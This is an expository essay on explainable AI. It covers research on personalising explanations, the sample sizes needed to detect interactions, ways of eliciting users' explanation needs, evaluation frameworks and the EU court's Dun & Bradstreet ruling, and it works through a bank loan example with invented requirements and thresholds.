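Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mostly benefited people high in need for cognition. They worry that it could widen the gap between these people, who already did better on the task, and people low in need for cognition. They base their conclusion mainly on the second and third rows, where the improvements were statistically significant only for the high group. But the improvement in the first row was significant for both groups and nearly equal in size.

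The statistics blog Data Colada describes a common mistake in studies like this: concluding that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. The researchers would have to test the difference between the improvements. In the second row, the improvements are 9 points and 3 points, so the difference is 6. Each of the four averages has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 2 points, so the standard error of the difference is roughly √(4 × 2²), or 4 points. A result usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so this difference is not significant.

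Even if the difference is real, it is little reason to use different designs for the two groups, because neither group caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the forcing designs. A better reason might be that people high in need for cognition liked and trusted the forcing designs less, while the others rated both kinds of design about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people low in the trait might therefore accept stricter measures.

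### Eight characteristics and few connections

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked whether research on personalisation was a "rabbit hole". They had 149 people check an AI that flagged toxic comments. The AI's explanations, made with LIME, highlighted the words that had influenced it most. They recorded participants' age, gender, experience with AI and "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They compared these with how much participants engaged with the system, trusted it and thought they understood it, and with their scores on a 12-question test about it.

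Only age and openness were reliably related to any of these outcomes, and only to the test scores. Older people and more open people scored lower. With personality held constant, people 20 years older scored about 1.1 points lower out of 15 on average. Age and all five personality traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The result for openness may be a measurement error, since the short personality questionnaire is known to measure that trait less well. People's ratings of their own understanding were almost unrelated to their scores (a correlation of 0.01), so a system that adapted to those ratings would not have been adapting to how well people understood, as measured by the test.

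Nimmo and colleagues suspect that researchers study such characteristics partly because recruitment platforms often supply age and gender, and because one paper on a trait leads to another. Adapting explanations to them would be harder. Users would have to fill in a questionnaire, which is hardly worthwhile for a system they use once, and a designer who knows that older users score lower still does not know what to change. Nimmo and colleagues recommend first working on the larger differences between groups such as developers, subject experts and auditors.

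That advice seems sound, but the experiment did not test tailoring, because everyone saw the same kind of explanation. Suppose two groups of loan officers both score 60% with a chart, but with a written explanation the first scores 70% and the second 50%. A study that used only the chart would show no difference in understanding between the groups, yet the bank could help the first group by giving it text. Conversely, older people might score lower with every kind of explanation, leaving no better version to give them.

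### Why the effect of a trait is hard to detect

Settling the matter would require much larger studies, for a reason Gelman (2018) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Suppose a new explanation raises test scores by 5 points among officers high in need for cognition and by 3 points among those low in it. The average gain (the main effect) is 4 points, and the difference between the gains (the interaction) is 2 points.

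Suppose also that N officers take part, half of them in each trait group, and that half of each group sees the new explanation. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors are

main effect: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

interaction: √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The main effect compares two averages, each based on half of the officers. The interaction combines four averages, each based on a quarter of them, so its standard error is twice as large. In this example the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, so its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of officers, the study needs 16 times as many officers to detect the interaction equally well. With a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80% chance of detection would require 784 officers for the main effect and 12,544 for the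 interaction.

With only 784 officers, the chance of detecting the interaction is about 10%. A significant estimate would, on average, be more than three times the interaction's true size, because only unusually large estimates would reach significance.

The factor of 16 depends on how large the interaction is relative to the main effect. In a follow-up, Gelman (2023) shows that it falls to 4 if the two are equal, as when one group gains 10 points and the other 30. It falls to 1 if one group gains 40 points and the other nothing. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* similarly distinguishes between effects that shrink, disappear or reverse in one group. Tailoring needs a reversal, where each group does better with a different explanation. The interaction is then always at least twice the main effect, so the argument for 16 times the sample doesn't apply.

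Detecting a modest reversal can still take many people. If the new explanation raised one group's scores by 3 points and lowered the other's by 3, a study would need about 1,400 officers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer if everyone tried both explanations, as in the first music study, but that study had only 71 people.

Testing many traits adds a further problem. If no trait has any effect, the chance that at least one of k independent tests comes out significant at the usual 5% threshold is

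1 − 0.95ᵏ

If no characteristic has a real effect, testing seven of them against one outcome gives a 30% chance of at least one false positive, assuming independent tests at the 5% level. With eight characteristics and four outcomes, as in Nimmo and colleagues' study, the chance is 81%. Their result for age is strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but their result for openness is not. Bahel and colleagues list other studies in which the effect of explanations depended on neuroticism, decision-making style or skill at a game, but the traits, explanations and outcomes vary so much that few of the findings confirm one another. Bahel and colleagues chose their own two traits from earlier results before their experiment, which makes a false positive much less likely than searching for a trait afterwards.

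### Fitting an explanation to a role, a task or a question

The bank can tell auditors from applicants without a personality questionnaire. Kim and colleagues (2024), whose work Bahel and colleagues summarise, showed patients and clinicians explanations at two levels of detail from a simulated system for managing a speech impairment. Patients preferred less detail and clinicians preferred more, although this reversal between roles was again only in preference.

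There is better evidence for fitting explanations to tasks. In the experiments that Chen, Johnson and colleagues used to check their simulated users, people answered what-if questions better with LIME and spotted a fault in the data better with SHAP. The results imply that a developer who did both tasks equally often would average 58.7% correct with LIME alone, 54.4% with SHAP alone and 68.4% with the better method for each task. The groups were small, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the differences are large and are in performance rather than preference.

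A user's goal can also differ from one session to the next. According to Bahel and colleagues, Hostetter and colleagues (2023) adapted a tutoring system's explanations to whether a student mainly wanted to learn or to finish efficiently. Each explanation was a single sentence on why it would be useful to follow the system's suggestion, and these explanations improved learning. They seem closer to encouragement than to an account of how the AI reached its suggestion, so the result is little evidence of whether students understood the system.

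The question a user has just asked is the most specific thing an explanation can be fitted to. An applicant who asks "Would it help to close my credit card?" reveals what they want and what they don't know, so the bank doesn't have to guess either from a profile. Language models make such exchanges easy to provide, but researchers have measured their benefits in different ways. Xuan and colleagues tested what people understood, while the study of 22 clinicians using a conversational AI measured accuracy, time, effort and trust.

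A chatbot could also help because it gives people more information or holds their attention longer. To find out whether the fit matters, the bank could let one group of applicants ask questions and show each person in a second group the answers given to someone in the first. Both groups would then read the same text. If the first group did better on a test afterwards, choosing the questions must have helped.

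Answering people's questions will not meet every need, because people have to know what to ask, and Xuan and colleagues' interviewees rarely noticed what was missing. An applicant who wrongly assumes that the bank has their correct income won't ask about it, so the bank should show each applicant the income it has on file for them.

### Explanations that fit what the user already believes

Schneider and Handali warn that fitting an explanation to a user's beliefs can make it less faithful to the model. In their example, a classifier recognises a bird mainly by its body, while the user would look at the head. A personalised heatmap might emphasise the eyes and beak, which the user would find easier to accept. But if the classifier could not have identified the bird from its head, the heatmap is misleading.

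The same could happen at the bank if a refused applicant believes that lenders care most about job stability. The bank could truthfully say that the applicant's short time in their current job lowered the score. But in the earlier deletion example, time in the job accounted for only 3 points and late payments for 12. The applicant would find the explanation convincing and might stay in an unwanted job for years to gain 3 points.

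Fitting an explanation to the user doesn't have to make it less faithful to the model. If two features matter equally to the model, the bank can start with the one that means more to the applicant. Changing the wording or the number of examples need not alter the facts either. The danger is in choosing facts because they agree with what the user already believes. Jung and Nardelli's formula scores an explanation by what it adds to the user's knowledge, so it would favour facts the user doesn't already know. Contrastive explanations can also start from the user's own reasoning, to show where it differs from the AI's decision.

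A language model that rewrites explanations for each reader can make more kinds of mistakes than a program that only reorders a list. The bank can limit the risk by computing the figures separately, as Xuan and colleagues did, and by checking every version against the credit model. Schneider and Handali recommend comparing fitted and unfitted explanations on faithfulness and on how well people understand them. They also list fairness as a requirement, and one way to meet it is to give everyone explanations of the same quality. Explanations that follow people's beliefs would fail that requirement in a particularly harmful way, because the applicants with the most mistaken ideas about the model would get the least accurate explanations of it.

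## How is a need for explanation found and turned into a testable requirement?

A bank that wants to test its explanations, or fit them to individual users, first has to find out what those users need explained. It then has to describe each need precisely enough to check whether an explanation meets it. An aim such as "loan officers should understand the score" is reasonable but too vague for any experiment to show that the bank had missed it.

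### Why asking people is not enough

The obvious method is to ask people what they want explained, and *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. If the bank shows its officers a list of possible explanations and asks which they would like, they tend to accept whatever is offered, because saying yes seems to have no downside. Droste and colleagues noticed this in an earlier study and called it the why-not mentality. If the bank asks an open question instead, officers have to imagine when they might have wanted an explanation, and their answers may differ from what they would want at the time. This is known as hypothetical bias.

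One remedy is to ask people about their needs just after they have requested an explanation from an AI system. Hoffman and colleagues wrote a Curiosity Checklist for this, on which respondents tick their reasons for asking, such as wanting to know what the AI will do next, why it didn't decide differently, or what they missed when it surprised them. Their answers help a designer choose the kind of explanation. Respondents have already acted on their need, so it is unlikely to be imaginary, but the checklist misses people who never ask for an explanation.

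Another way to find these needs is to offer explanations everywhere and record which ones people open, as Deters and others tried in a 2023 study. Opening an explanation takes some effort, so people have a reason not to open them all. However, somebody has to write every explanation in advance, including those nobody will open, which Deters and colleagues consider impractical for large systems. Like the checklist, this method misses people who don't realise they need an explanation.

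Deters and others have also tried sensors that measure sweating and pulse, which change with a person's emotions. Some results were promising, but the signals were not reliable enough to show when someone needed an explanation.

### Signs that someone is stuck

Deters and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that are easier to record. They asked 66 adults to name the last three programs they had used and describe up to five occasions per program when they had needed an explanation. For each occasion, participants wrote what they had done and how they had felt. Two researchers sorted the answers into a catalogue of indicators.

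| Kind of indicator | Number | Examples from the catalogue | What it might look like at the bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | 17 | Going back and forth between screens, cancelling or repeating an action | An officer submits the same application twice |
| System events | 8 | Errors, long loading times, unusual responses, first use after an update | A regular customer's score drops by 20 points in a month |
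| Emotions and physical reactions | 14 | Annoyance, frowning, sighing | An officer groans at the screen |

Going back and forth was the most common behaviour, with 44 mentions, and accompanied 32 of the 99 needs about how to do something with the software. Another 35 needs were about why the software had behaved as it did, which is closer to explaining a credit score. About 90% of these came with recognisable behaviour, most often restarting the program or repeating an action, perhaps to work out the system by trial and error. Behaviour was a much poorer sign of needs about unfamiliar terms and subject matter, where it accompanied only four of 15, and of needs about privacy and security, where it accompanied one of 11.

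These figures show how often people behave in a certain way when they need an explanation, but a designer also has to know how often that behaviour indicates a need. Suppose officers open 1,000 applications and need an explanation for 100 of them. They go back and forth between screens in 32 of those 100, and also in 90 of the other 900, perhaps to compare two documents. If the software offered an explanation every time they did this, 90 of its 122 explanations would be unnecessary. The real proportion can't be calculated from the study, because participants only described occasions when they had needed an explanation. Deters and colleagues plan to test this and describe the catalogue as preliminary.

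The study also relied on people's memories, so it missed anything they did without noticing. An indicator still needs its own threshold. For example, the catalogue includes rapid clicking on something that doesn't respond, and Deters and colleagues suggest a guideline of five to ten clicks within a short period.

A sign that someone is stuck doesn't always mean they need an explanation. An officer who keeps switching between the score and the applicant's payslip may just need to see both on one screen. The indicators don't help much with applicants, who receive a letter and never use the bank's software, so the bank would have to study their phone calls, complaints and appeals.

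### Finding needs on paper

All of these methods except a survey require at least a prototype. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues, 2027; preprint from November 2026) tested whether people can identify needs from a written description instead. A use case table lists the steps a user and a system take to reach a goal. At the bank, one step might be "The system displays the applicant's score", and an officer might write next to it, "Which income figure did it use?"

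The participants were 13 employees of a German electricity grid company. They read six use cases for Envilio, a grid design program the company had recently introduced, and six for Microsoft Teams, which they already used every day. A text field beside each step let them note anything they needed explained. About half started with each program, and the session took 40 to 50 minutes.

Two researchers identified 153 needs in the notes, 105 for Envilio and 48 for Teams, and a third settled disagreements. Of these needs, 67 concerned the system's behaviour, 52 how to use it, 23 unfamiliar terms and subject matter, 10 privacy and security, and one the user interface. The first two researchers agreed on the category 76% of the time. Burgath and colleagues take this as a sign that participants expressed their needs clearly, which seems fair, but it doesn't show that the needs were real.

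They also compared the number of needs with results from earlier studies that used the same categories.

| Method | Needs per person | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use case tables | 12 | 45 |
| Interviews | 12 | 34 |
| Focus groups, first study | 10 | 60 |
| Focus groups, second study | 5 | 54 |
| Online survey | 2 | not reported |

Use case tables therefore did as well as interviews by this count, without needing an interviewer. But the studies covered different software and different people, and a longer list is not necessarily better. An empty field beside every step could easily encourage the why-not mentality, though there is some evidence that this effect was limited. The 13 participants read 143 steps each, 1,859 in total, and wrote notes on only 165 of them, about 9%.

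Hypothetical bias is harder to rule out. The participants knew Teams well, so they could picture the screens. People reading about an unbuilt system would have to imagine much more. Burgath and colleagues want to find out whether the needs people note on paper also arise when they use the software. They cite an older study of usability problems by Hornbæk and colleagues, which suggests that the overlap may be small. In that study, 24% of the problem types came up both when experts inspected use cases and when people tried the software, 42% came up only in the inspection, and 34% only in the trial. A bank should probably use both methods, and treat a need found only on paper as a guess until an officer encounters it while using the software.

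### Which qualities matter for which use?

Once the bank establishes that officers need to know when a score is unreliable, it still has to decide what a good explanation would be like. For *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 XAI experts and 32 online workers with investing experience to rate the importance of 12 qualities of explanations on a five-point scale. Each expert considered one of five applications, including loan evaluation, and the online workers considered a personal investment tool. Everyone rated the qualities separately for several contexts of use, three of which correspond to users at the bank.

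| Context of use | User at the bank | Highest-rated qualities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision support | Loan officer | Conveys the AI's uncertainty (4.31), admits the explanation's own limits (4.24), faithfulness (4.22) |
| Model improvement (experts only) | Developer | Faithfulness (4.61), stability (4.27), conveys the AI's uncertainty (4.24) |
| Model auditing | Auditor | Faithfulness (4.66), admits the explanation's own limits (4.36), completeness (4.28) |

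Experts rated completeness among the most important qualities for auditing but gave it only 3.34 for decision support. They rated being easy to understand at 4.07 for decision support and 3.60 for auditing, presumably because an auditor has more time. The type of application made no significant difference to the ratings, but with only about seven experts per application, the study could have missed a real difference.

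None of the contexts fits the refused applicant very well. But Liao and colleagues found that the online workers valued explanations tailored to their needs more than the experts did (3.88 against 3.14 overall), so a bank that consulted only experts might set the wrong priorities.

The ratings are opinions about imagined situations, so they can be biased in the same ways as other surveys of needs. For decision support, all 12 qualities averaged above the midpoint of the scale. Liao and colleagues advise caution about the exact numbers.

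They suggest using the ratings as weights. A designer would score an explanation on each quality, multiply each score by its weight for the context, and add up the results. The total can help compare explanations, but it would make a bad requirement because high scores on some qualities can hide a fatal weakness in another. With the weights for decision support, an explanation that scored zero on ease of understanding and full marks on everything else would still earn 91% of the available points. A requirement should instead set a minimum for each quality the user can't do without.

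### Designs that others can reuse

In spring 2025, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to design evaluations that others could reuse. Stumpf, Teso and Daly report in *Explainability in Focus* that the participants found Liao and colleagues' list too technical. It left out mental effort, satisfaction and the performance of the person and the AI together, among other things. The participants also recommended measuring both how well users think they understand and how well they actually do, so that researchers can spot overconfidence. They recommended analysing the answers to individual questions instead of adding them up into one score.

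In one of their designs, nurses decide which patient gets an available intensive care bed. They first choose on their own, then see an AI's ranking of the patients and choose again. One group sees only the ranking, a second also sees counterfactual explanations, and a third sees which features made the AI rank one patient above another. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the researchers report results separately for cases where it is right and cases where it is wrong. The design transfers easily to loan officers.

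For auditing, by contrast, the participants considered team performance irrelevant. They wanted to measure whether the auditor really understands the system and whether the explanations are faithful and stable and cover enough cases. They also listed the auditor's trust in the system, which seems a strange target because a good explanation of a discriminatory model should reduce that trust.

The designs leave some practical problems unsolved. One would show medical experts 20 images, of which the AI gets only three wrong, because more mistakes might destroy their trust in it. But each expert can then catch only none, one, two or all three of the mistakes, so a study would need many experts to detect a modest improvement.

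At the same seminar, Nava Tintarev pointed out that researchers have rarely repeated one another's XAI experiments. Tintarev had worked on a series of replications with group recommenders, which suggest something for several people at once, such as a restaurant. Tintarev highlighted the choice of comparison condition, whether each person sees one version or several, whether the people judging the explanation belong to the group, and how hard the task is. If a requirement leaves these design choices open, two teams could test the same explanation against it and reach opposite conclusions.

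In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) propose an order for the tests. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and their framework is for explanations that clinicians see. The first test is for consistency, their term for stability. The second is for plausibility, or agreement with what experts would point to, and the third is for fidelity, or faithfulness. Only explanations that pass all three are tested for usefulness, by having clinicians do the task with and without them. This order is meant to avoid wasting clinicians' time on poor explanations.

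The researchers tried the first three tests on two kinds of heatmap for a program that finds breast lesions, using 150 artificial mammograms. Because the images were artificial, they knew where each lesion was. The heatmaps changed noticeably when the researchers lowered the radiation dose or rotated the image, even though the program's accuracy stayed the same. One method, Ablation CAM, was better than the other, Eigen CAM, at both highlighting the lesions and reflecting what the program had used.

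Requiring explanations to be plausible before checking their fidelity is risky, because a faithful explanation of a flawed model can look implausible. In Lago and colleagues' own example, a heatmap correctly shows that a program relies on patient information in the background of an image. That heatmap would fail the second test, plausibility, and never reach the third, fidelity. At the bank, the same rule would reject an explanation showing that the model relies on postcodes, which an auditor may need to see. Recording plausibility without requiring it, and investigating any explanation that is faithful but implausible, would be safer.

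Lago and colleagues set no pass marks. They leave it to the people responsible for each application to choose thresholds and justify them.

### What standards and courts require

Official texts don't supply the missing number either. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the US standards agency NIST, includes the principle that explanations should be meaningful, which means that the people they are intended for can understand them. NIST recognises that this depends on the audience, but it doesn't specify how many people must understand or how to test them. The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes methods for meeting different stakeholders' explainability objectives over a system's life cycle and gives guidance on choosing an approach, but it sets no pass mark for users' understanding.

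The law is more demanding, at least for applicants. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result and learned little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information CK received even suggested that CK was creditworthy.

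An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each fact about CK, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after. But on 27 February 2025 the EU court ruled that people in CK's position have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because people have to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. A complete record is therefore not an adequate explanation for the applicant, even if it is faithful.

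The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But it required that people be able to understand which of their data the company had used, and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". A counterfactual that mentions only open loans doesn't tell an applicant that the bank also used their income. A bank that relied on the Court's suggestion alone might leave applicants unable to spot the mistake they had grounds to contest.

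The ruling applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but having an officer sign the refusal might not exempt the bank. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post on these laws, the Court had already held in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if it plays a determining role in whether the lender grants credit. The post also reports that a new EU consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, entitles consumers to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" whenever automated processing is used to assess their creditworthiness.

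The Court set no numerical threshold, and it would be hard to derive one from its reasoning. The right belongs to each person, so an applicant who can't understand the letter has a complaint even if 95% of other applicants can. A test on a sample of applicants can be good evidence that a letter is intelligible, but it can't prove that the bank has met its duty to any particular applicant.

### Two requirements for the bank

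The bank therefore has to set its own thresholds. These two requirements, with invented figures, show what it would have to specify.

| | Loan officer | Refused applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need | Noticing when a score rests on wrong data | Contesting a mistake and knowing what to change |
| User group | Officers who have used the model for at least three months | People refused a loan in the past year, including enough who read the letter in a second language |
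| Task | Decide 20 past applications in three minutes each. In four of them, the model used a figure that contradicts a document in the file | Read letters to two invented applicants. Find the wrong income in one, say how to contest it, and pick the change that would bring the other's score to 50 |
| Metric | Share of the flawed scores caught, and share of sound scores wrongly questioned | Share of people who get all three parts right |
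| Comparison condition | Other officers see the same applications and scores without explanations | Other people read the bank's current letter |
| Threshold | At least 10 percentage points more flawed scores caught, and at most 3 points more sound scores questioned | At least 80% overall and 70% in each named group, with no group doing worse than with the current letter |

The officers' task uses planted mistakes because the bank doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid. It also counts false alarms, since an officer who questioned every score would catch all the mistakes. Flawed scores are much more common in the test than in practice, which may make officers more suspicious than usual. The comparison group sees the same share of flawed scores, so the difference between the groups is more trustworthy than either group's own result.

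The 10-point threshold should be based on what the explanations would cost and save. Suppose the bank handles 10,000 applications a year, of which 300 have flawed scores. If officers spend 30 seconds reading each explanation, that takes 83 hours a year, or about £3,300 at £40 an hour. If each undetected flawed score costs the bank £500, the explanations have to help officers catch about seven more a year, just over 2% of the 300, to cover the cost of the reading time. A 10-point threshold leaves room for the cost of building the explanations and dealing with false alarms. The calculation excludes the harm to applicants who are mistakenly refused, which would be a reason to accept an even smaller improvement.

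The bank also has to decide whether the threshold applies to the measured improvement or to the improvement it can be confident of. Suppose 60 officers see explanations and 60 don't, and the share of mistakes they catch varies from officer to officer with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the explanations raise the average by 12 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 23. The measured improvement passes, but the true one could be too small to justify the reading time. The bank could require both a measured improvement of at least 10 points and a lower limit above the break-even point of about 2. This result would narrowly fail the second condition, and the bank would have to test more officers or improve the explanations.

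For applicants, it matters that the metric counts only people who get all three parts right. If 90% of applicants got each part right and their mistakes were unrelated, only 73% would get all three right. The average over the three parts would still be 90%, which would pass comfortably, even though more than a quarter of applicants could not do something they needed to do.

### When the average passes and a group fails

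Suppose 200 people read the new letter and another 200 read the current one. In each group, 40 people read it in a second language.

| | Current letter | New letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-language readers | 96 of 160 (60%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
| Second-language readers | 24 of 40 (60%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Everyone | 120 of 200 (60%) | 162 of 200 (81%) |

The new letter passes the overall threshold of 80% and beats the current letter by 21 points. But fewer than half of the second-language readers can use it, and they seem to do worse with it than with the current letter. Perhaps the new letter reads more naturally because it uses idioms. If the requirement had covered only the average, the bank would have adopted the new letter and counted it as a success.

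The drop from 60% to 45% could still be due to chance, because the groups are small. With 40 people, the 95% confidence interval around 45% extends about 15 points either way. To narrow that to 7 points, the bank would need about 200 second-language readers for each letter. An ordinary sample would include far fewer, so the bank would have to recruit them specially.

Small groups also make the burden of proof important. If a letter passes unless the bank finds clear evidence that a group does badly, the easiest way to pass is to test very few people from that group. If the bank must instead show that the group's true success rate is above 70%, about 34 of the 40 would have to get everything right. The second rule is fairer to the applicants and gives the bank a reason to recruit more of them. The bank should also name the groups before the test. If it chose them afterwards, it could leave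 out a group with an embarrassing result, and if it looked through dozens of groups, it would probably find one that did badly by chance.
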